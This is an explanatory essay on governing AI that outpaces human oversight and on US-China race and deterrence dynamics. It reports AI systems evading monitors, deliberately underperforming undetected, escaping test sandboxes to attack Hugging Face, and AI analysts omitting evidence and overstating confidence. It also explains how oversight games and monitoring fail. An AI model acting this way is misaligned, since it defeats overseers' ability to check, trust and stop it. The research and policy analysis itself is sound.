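# Governance frameworks for AI that exceeds human oversight, and the obstacles among rival states

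## What it means for AI to exceed human oversight

Human oversight of AI is the ability of people to understand what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Proposals for governing advanced AI start from the worry that this ability shrinks as the systems improve. The extreme case is *superintelligence*, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026, US officials have also used "super intelligence" loosely for AI in general.) *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. Oversight can fail well before AI reaches superintelligence, and it partly failed in the summer of 2026.

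*Frontier developers* are the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI of their time. They depend on *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI, which is measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Training produces *model weights*, the model's learned numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Governments can count the chips in a building much more easily than they can keep track of a file of weights.

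*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In its full form, humans are not involved. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it was starting to happen across the industry and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He and others now propose limits on it for this reason. Fully automated research would also remove humans from the work in which they might notice that a new model had gone wrong.

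### Judging the work

When a model writes a proof or a large program that its supervisor could not have written, the supervisor may be unable to tell whether it is sound. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a very simple approach, in which people chatted with an unreliable language model while working on hard tasks. The early result was encouraging, since these people did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did unaided. However, the assistant had not been set up to work against its users.

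Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, added the opponent. They staged games between a *Guard*, typically the weaker model, which tries to keep oversight working, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat it. Language models played both roles. From the win rates of the pairings the researchers gave each model two Elo ratings, on the scale that chess uses, one as Guard and one as Houdini. A Guard rated $E_G$ then beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

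$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from users' votes between pairs of answers. In theory, skill at a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play it, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once extra intelligence no longer helps.

Engels and colleagues used the ratings to analyze a popular plan for controlling superintelligence. In this plan, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one, and so on. The plan works only if every check succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The researchers calculated the best number of steps for each game and reported results for a 400-point gap in general ability, at which users would prefer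 the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven.

| Game | The Guard's job | The Houdini's aim | Success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players and vote it out | Stay hidden while eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Persuade the judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | Plant a fault that passes the ordinary tests | 10.0% |
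| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI contained | Win trust and escape | 9.4% |

Even debate, the apparent exception, has a success rate of only 51.7%, which is barely better than no oversight because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that many of the planted faults were obvious to humans, that the Houdinis were prompted to misbehave, and that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The 9.4% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the odds of containing a real superintelligence. More encouragingly, smarter Guards did better in Debate and Wargames while smarter Houdinis gained almost nothing, so it may be possible to design checks that favour the overseer. But the study undercuts the assumption that a chain of weaker AI supervisors will work by default.

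The *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, has greatly helped developers judge their models because people and monitoring software can read it. It is becoming less useful for this purpose. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

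OpenAI cautioned that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. It also reported that it saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. So Astra seems to be better behaved but harder to check. This combination is a problem because a model that can hide its abilities on request weakens any test that assumes it is doing its best.

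Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen without appearing as text. Outside researchers worried more that other companies would copy the technique and push it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

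### Keeping up

Oversight that usually works is still likely to fail eventually if it has to work many times. If each round of oversight fails with probability $p$, and a single failure is permanent, then the chance of keeping control through $n$ rounds is $(1-p)^n$. Engels and colleagues give a version of this formula as a control "half life". With a 10% chance of failure per round, control is more likely to be lost than kept after seven rounds. Faster development means more rounds per year, so that point comes sooner.

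The best evidence on speed and volume comes from an accident in July 2026. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents undergoing internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. No human had directed them to. Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent on 16 July without knowing whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its own agents the next day and disclosed this on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's technical account, that the company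 had missed, or failed to act on, several signs of trouble weeks earlier.

It was also hard to find out afterwards what had happened. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They concluded from 1.2 million cached entries and roughly 1,300 very long transcripts that about 700 agents had joined the attack. This was more material than they could read in six days. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) recounts that they used AI agents as analysts, and that these repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

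Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, saw the affair as a failed real-world test of the idea that people will have plenty of their own AI to use against a rogue one. That slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI was running the agents under reduced safeguards. But the investigators did end up in the Guard's position, because there was so much material that they had to have a model read it and then judge the model's work.

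### Stopping the system

To shut off a rogue agent, someone has to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it runs on and the people responsible, and have a way to force that hardware to shut down. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes these requirements in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*. In July, the tracing took nine days from the start of the attack. The rest was comparatively easy because OpenAI controlled the models' weights and the test runs. It began halting those runs on the day of the alert.

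Nothing made public about the July incident shows that the developer was unable to switch off the system once the developer knew what was happening. A developer's ability to do so would change if the weights were on somebody else's machines. Joseph's example is a data centre in a country where the United States has no practical power of enforcement.

### Where measurement stands

The usual measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that it doubles roughly every seven months. More recent estimates are shorter. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, before a correction that lowered recent models' scores. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber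 capability advancing?*, found about four months using a stricter version that requires 80% success. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, about the level Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached.

Whether AI progress has sped up again is disputed. Amodei says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking of its Mythos models also suggests a speed-up, but that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent one as of August. In *At a glance*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list their own August finding, based on two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.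 For now, the claim of a sudden acceleration is based mostly on what the companies say, and the Institute for Progress considers policymakers poorly equipped to check it.

### The case for ordinary institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor are also the leading critics of the view set out above. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (since renamed after the essay), presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A "normal" technology can still be a major one. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan puts AI perhaps on the scale of electricity. He argues that a new capability has to pass through products, organisations and regulators before it changes much, which takes decades, and longest where mistakes are dangerous. Meanwhile,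 he and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They regard the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent.

Slow adoption of AI need not delay an attacker, so writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute rely on *resilience* against misuse, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In May 2026 they pointed to automated tools that have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders turned to their own use. They see attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading as brittle, because such attempts depend on a single chokepoint, AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and adversaries can match the most advanced systems within months. They would rather put the effort into protecting hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic biology. If they are right, much of what states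 might negotiate over superintelligence addresses the wrong problem.

The July attack is awkward for this view because slow adoption protects the public from products on their way to market, and the model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. Narayanan and Kapoor largely concede this in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from September 2026. They write that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They defend the rest of their view, arguing that known control methods would have prevented the attack. They also say the misbehaviour came to light as their theory of gradual, visible change predicts, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their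 traces.

Much depends on whether agents stay bad at hiding their traces, and the Astra results are a modest reason to doubt that they will. One of the July investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control can be enough without *alignment*, meaning a system that reliably pursues what its developers intend. On that view, outside restraints only delay a system that keeps getting better at defeating them.

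The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* fairly questions how much the incident supports the stronger claim. According to Fortune's July 2026 account of the breach, OpenAI says the agents had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the test they had been set. Amodei himself calls the economic damage minimal, and his forecast that a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet within 6 to 12 months extrapolates from the event. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), blames training focused on narrow metrics and sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". His argument depends mostly on that condition, and the companies that would have to do the training and monitoring are the ones that fell short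 in July.

### The missing inspector

Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation already acts as a speed limit, and one of their examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. This kind of regulation depends on an inspector who can examine a finished product, compare it with a standard, and reject it.

There is no agreed standard for judging a frontier model. Engels and colleagues cite US limits of fewer than $10^{-5}$ fatalities per flight hour for aircraft and a core-damage frequency below $10^{-4}$ per year for nuclear reactors. The nearest equivalent figures for oversight of advanced AI come from parlour games, in which oversight mostly fails. Testing is also unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in use, even though it had no ability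 to underperform on purpose. An inspector who examined only finished products would never have seen the model that attacked Hugging Face.

A competent inspector would need to be inside the company. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation requires, among other things, running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Few public bodies could use such access today, and the Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year to build the capacity. Amodei prefers a model based on bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, which fits the problem better than product approval does. But a bank supervisor's authority comes from a government and ends at that government's border, so the US and China could not use this model to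 inspect each other's laboratories.

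## Why rival states find it hard to hold back

Two governments can both build AI that exceeds human oversight even if they fear losing control of it and would prefer that nobody build it. No inspector has authority over both, so each has to guess what the other will do, and each will keep building if it expects the other to.

### An illustrative game

In a simple game, two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs here are made up to show the logic, and nobody has measured the real ones. If both states hold back, each gets 5. If only one races and keeps control of what it builds, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race and control holds, each has an even chance of getting 10 or 0, so its expected payoff is 5. But whether one state races or both do, there is a probability $p$ that control is lost, in which case both get −100, even if one of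 them held back.

A lone racer therefore expects

$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

If its rival holds back, the state gets 5 by holding back too. Racing alone is better only if $10 - 110p > 5$, which means that $p$ is below 1/22, or about 4.5%. Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. At $p$ = 1%, for example, both race and each expects 3.95 instead of 5.

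Now suppose that $p$ is 10%, whether one state races or both do. The table gives the payoff to one of the states.

| | Its rival restrains | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 5 | −10 |
| It races | −1 | −5.5 |

Neither state wants to race alone any more. But if its rival is racing, a state does better by racing too (a payoff of −5.5) than by holding back (−10), because a state that holds back faces the same risk of catastrophe and gives up its chance of winning. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing course on its own.

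Which of them the states end up with depends on trust. A state that thinks its rival will restrain with probability $q$ expects $15q - 10$ from restraint and $4.5q - 5.5$ from racing. It should restrain only if $q$ is at least 3/7, or about 43%. For other levels of risk the condition is

$$q > \frac{1-p}{21p}$$

The required confidence falls from about 90% when $p$ is 5% to 19% when $p$ is 20%, so restraint is easier when both states recognise the danger. But if a second racer adds nothing to the risk, restraint is never the best reply to a rival that is certain to race.

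That last assumption is doubtful, since two projects mean two chances of an accident. If each project independently carries a 10% risk, the combined risk is 19%, and racing against a racer is worth about −15, which is worse than the −10 from holding back. Above a combined risk of 1/7, about 14.3%, a state should hold back whatever its rival does.

The states may also disagree about $p$. Suppose one puts it at 1% and the other at 10%, regardless of how many race. The optimist races whatever the other does. The pessimist expects this and races too, though it believes both should have stopped. If the pessimist instead thinks its own entry would raise the risk from 10% to 19%, it stays out and the optimist races alone. In both cases the less worried state determines the outcome, which gives governments a reason to appear less worried than they are.

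The calculations so far treat coming second as getting nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. The precedent is the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Suppose a state values defeat at −50. If its rival races, racing too is worth about −35 and holding back is worth −55, even if a second racer raises the risk of losing control to 19%. Restraint then makes sense only if the state is at least 77% sure that its rival will also hold back.

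### Racing to the Precipice

Developers usually have to decide how much care to take, rather than simply whether to race or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models that decision.

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with all values equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ it does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger $\mu$ is,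 the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. When $\mu$ is small, a mediocre team can win by dropping its precautions.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$ to it. On the other side of the ledger, it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that event it has just made its own AI more dangerous by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the cost balance when

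$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

with $s$ capped at 1. The probability of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$, or zero once $\mu$ reaches $en$. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. No team wants a disaster, and each is taking exactly the precautions that serve it best given what the others do.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu$ set to 2, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

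| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its precautions depend only on its lead over the runner-up. If that lead is $\Delta$, its safety level is $\Delta/e$, so a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions. Teams without this knowledge cannot tell when the race is close, so they do not cut their precautions in response.

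Ignorance is always safest in the model, but the other patterns have exceptions. When both $\mu$ and enmity are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. If teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is high, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In 2013 the researchers thought the real situation was close to ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is no longer very plausible. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), describes leading laboratories changing places on public leaderboards every month, which puts them nearer the right-hand column.

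The model by Armstrong and colleagues covers only what teams know about each other's capability, so it is limited evidence against arms control. It suggests that inspectors who reveal that a race is close could make the front-runner careless. But it gives a team no way to learn that its rival has kept its precautions, which is the assurance an agreement would have to provide. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and making agreements to escape the equilibrium, and they acknowledge that secrecy would get in the way of trust.

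### The security dilemma

The players in both models know what game they are playing, but governments have to infer it from each other's behaviour. They therefore face the *security dilemma*, in which what one state does for its own safety makes its rivals less safe and provokes them to respond.

US controls on chip exports are a good example. From October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly out of fear of what a hostile state could do with advanced AI. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that China responded by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and that the technology company Huawei set about rebuilding the chip supply chain at home. Triolo also worries about Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing believed that American companies were using those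 chips to close in on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not.

AI makes the dilemma worse because states cannot easily measure each other's capabilities. Satellites can photograph missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two states can disagree about which is ahead even when they have the same evidence. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could find a rival's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon expects that countermeasures would defeat such schemes. Even if he is right, a government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent could still be quick to strike in a crisis.

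The case for racing partly undermines itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions that would justify an American race: that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both hold, China has every reason to treat an American attempt to build superintelligence as a mortal threat, and the race raises the risk of great-power war as well as of losing control of the AI.

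Arbel and Tokson add that the prize may not last. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The company disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models and trained their own models on them. In the illustrative game, if copying cut the lone winner's prize from 10 to 6, racing alone would appeal to a state only when $p$ was below about 1%.

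Some technological leads do last. The leaders in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have stayed ahead for decades. Recursive self-improvement might also let a small lead in AI grow faster than rivals could close it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, but the whole argument for a decisive advantage depends on that possibility.

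### Bargains that cannot bind

Even if the two states overcame their mistrust and reached a deal, the deal would have to survive the shift in power that AI causes.

Suppose the United States offers China a fixed share of the benefits of superintelligence in return for being allowed to build it first. While the system is being built, China has some means of enforcing the promise, because it can enter the race or cut off minerals. Afterwards it may have none, and would then have to rely on American goodwill. China can foresee this, so it refuses even if it likes the terms. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Fearon argued in 1995 that such problems are one reason rational states fight wars that both sides would rather avoid.

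The stakes for the weaker side could be very high. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall from power or China would no longer be a great power.

Some American proposals face this problem. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises it, authoritarian states could then adopt liberal democracy in exchange for AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military. From Beijing's perspective, this would mean negotiating after losing the ability to refuse. Rendall and colleagues object similarly to the proposal of Leopold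 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to build up a lead and then dictate a safety regime. He seems to assume that China would not start a war first.

They have doubts about preventive war themselves, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, attacks on data centres might not work, and many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI improving itself faster and faster.

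A mutual pause has a commitment problem too, because the state that was behind cannot credibly promise to stay behind. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, so Rendall and colleagues expect that states or companies could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Breaking out of an agreement would therefore become easier each year. But, more speculatively, advanced AI might also help states to monitor agreements and bind themselves to them.

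IAPS observes that China is unlikely to lose its standing if its AI stays nearly as good as America's, because what matters is the gap between the two countries. A deal that keeps the two sides roughly level is therefore more likely to last than one that lets either side win first and share later.

### Dual use and pressure at home

A compromise that bans dangerous AI and leaves the rest alone is difficult because AI is a *dual-use* technology, with both civilian and military applications. The same general model can help a hospital or an army, and better tools for defending computer networks are also better for attacking them. A government can therefore have grounds to fear a rival's programme even when both governments honestly describe their own as civilian.

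Triolo argues that American policymakers have taken this fear too far. He wrote in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with little or no connection to the military, and that Washington had largely misunderstood China's policy of fusing the civilian and military sectors. Even if he is right about the companies' intentions, a government could later put their models to military use. His stronger argument is that US planners ignore what AI could do for Chinese medicine or clean energy. A state that gives up advanced AI also gives up those benefits, so it loses more than it would by giving up a weapon.

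Firms and militaries also push governments toward racing. A company that wins a market or a contract keeps the profit, while a disaster would harm everyone. Transformer reports that American technology companies have cited competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions could leave the country behind Chinese competitors. According to a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on President Trump's AI Action Plan. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says help China.

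Defence spending, lobbying and official attitudes also make restraint harder. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the contractors Palantir and Scale AI lobbied for more and won large contracts. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the game's terms, he is treating $p$ as small or defeat as terrible.

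Industry's pursuit of profit does not fully explain the rivalry. A Transformer article, which draws on a paper by its author and Ó hÉigeartaigh, among others, acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the threat. The companies also disagree on policy. Anthropic calls for tighter export controls to beat China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by exporting its technology.

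### Whether there is a race

The argument so far assumes that both countries might try to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge University's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a critique he first circulated in 2025. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that the real race to AGI is between American companies.

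Their evidence comes mainly from Chinese policy. Most of China's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, its leaders had not made it a national priority, and there was no sign of a state crash programme. Government plans focused on spreading AI through the economy to move away from growth based on cheap exports. Beijing had also called for international cooperation on AI risks.

More recent documents mostly fit this picture. Transformer reported in May 2026 that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's compute, which a serious state project would require. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will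 lead to AGI, because they believe it needs a body and experience of the physical world.

Other evidence suggests that China may be racing towards AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing it, though with far less money than their American counterparts. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), notes a growing perception that China is no longer merely catching up, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Published plans also cannot rule out a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public".

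People who consider the race real often mean something broader than a sprint to superintelligence. In a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits (Ferguson 2026). The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. R Street's main concern in *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* is that China will export cheap digital systems and, with them, a techno-authoritarian order.

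The Trump administration has also used the word "race" loosely. In its 2025 action plan, it announced a race for "global dominance", but according to Transformer, several of its officials rejected the idea that AGI was near and defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Washington has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if it believed that the first state to reach superintelligence would take everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that states were not in a race to AGI, although some participants seemed to believe they were.

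There is strong evidence of intense competition over AI, but weak evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. Even if China isn't racing, the American government in the illustrative game has reason to race if it thinks China probably will. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, it only has to put that probability above 57%. The *Precipice* result can also arise among American companies, since the model applies to competing teams regardless of nationality.

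This is why critics object so strongly to talk of a race. Each time an official declares that one has begun, the other side has less reason to expect restraint. Arbel and Tokson argue that such talk can create the security dilemma it is supposed to describe. There is at least anecdotal evidence that it has an effect in China. The Trump administration released its action plan during the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting there said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

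## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that expects its rival to race can race too, hold back, or try to stop the rival. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, built a strategy on the third option in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

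### The argument

The case for MAIM has four steps.

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether the rival controls it or loses control of it.
2. Those states are able to sabotage the project before it succeeds.
3. They will therefore threaten to do so, and will carry out the threat if they have to.
4. A state that foresees this will not make the attempt.

Step 1 does not depend much on how likely a state thinks a loss of control is. Governments have grounds to interfere whether they expect a victorious rival to control superintelligence and dominate them, or to lose control of it and cause a catastrophe that harms them too.

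The threat of domination comes from a wide gap in AI capability between states. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that such a gap would open, because they put China only about six months behind the United States and thought it could very likely steal American model weights. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that recursive self-improvement, which they call an "intelligence recursion", could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who defended the paper, added that stealing the weights would itself be a kind of sabotage, because it closes the gap.

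How much a gap in AI capabilities would matter depends partly on nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence works as long as a state would have enough weapons left after a first strike to retaliate, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) repeats the warning that superior AI could undermine this. Delaney, who reviewed the MAIM debate for IAPS in December 2025, lists reasons to doubt the warning. States can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and even a clever attack on the weapons themselves might leave dozens of warheads usable.

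The evidence for step 2 is mostly about hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and the supply chain for the best chips as so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its effort to stay ahead.

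Steps 3 and 4 need no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM is the default outcome once states understand their situation. A single sufficiently alarmed rival can disable a project, so a state that wants to proceed has to reassure every rival. IAPS notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, since a state has to know what its rival is building and where. Covert sabotage comes next, with insiders or hackers spoiling a model's training or damaging equipment. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them are a step above that. Physical attacks on data centres are higher still, and *Superintelligence Strategy* presents them as a last resort that is probably unnecessary.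 Wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI are at the top.

Escalating slowly gives the target several chances to back down. It also lets the attacker learn whether a mild measure is enough, as David Abecassis explains in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which he wrote in his own name. A state may never need to escalate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses the same idea as a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, and says that countries might police themselves to avoid provoking an attack.

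Delaney's version of the ladder for IAPS has more extreme steps, including the assassination of leading researchers and, at the top, nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent. He thinks China would be far less likely to take these steps than to launch cyberattacks.

### Keeping the standoff stable

On their own, the four steps could easily produce a series of panicked attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that states tell each other in advance which projects they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. It also recommends that states improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that they need not use missiles, and that companies build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Under its proposals, governments would also distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary uses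 of AI and open their data centres to some form of inspection, perhaps with AI systems helping the inspectors.

MAIM requires each state to leave its own most advanced AI projects open to attack, because a rival would see heavily fortified development as preparation for a bid for dominance. According to IAPS, this means that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, since a rival that could not hack their computers might attack with missiles instead.

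Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. It can restrain governments, which have cities and data centres to lose, but it does little against terrorists. The second part, *nonproliferation*, aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and borrows from the control of fissile material. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect model weights from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. Nonproliferation fits awkwardly with leaving projects vulnerable to sabotage, because security measures must keep terrorists out and still let a rival's intelligence service in. This is possible in principle because the intelligence service is more capable.

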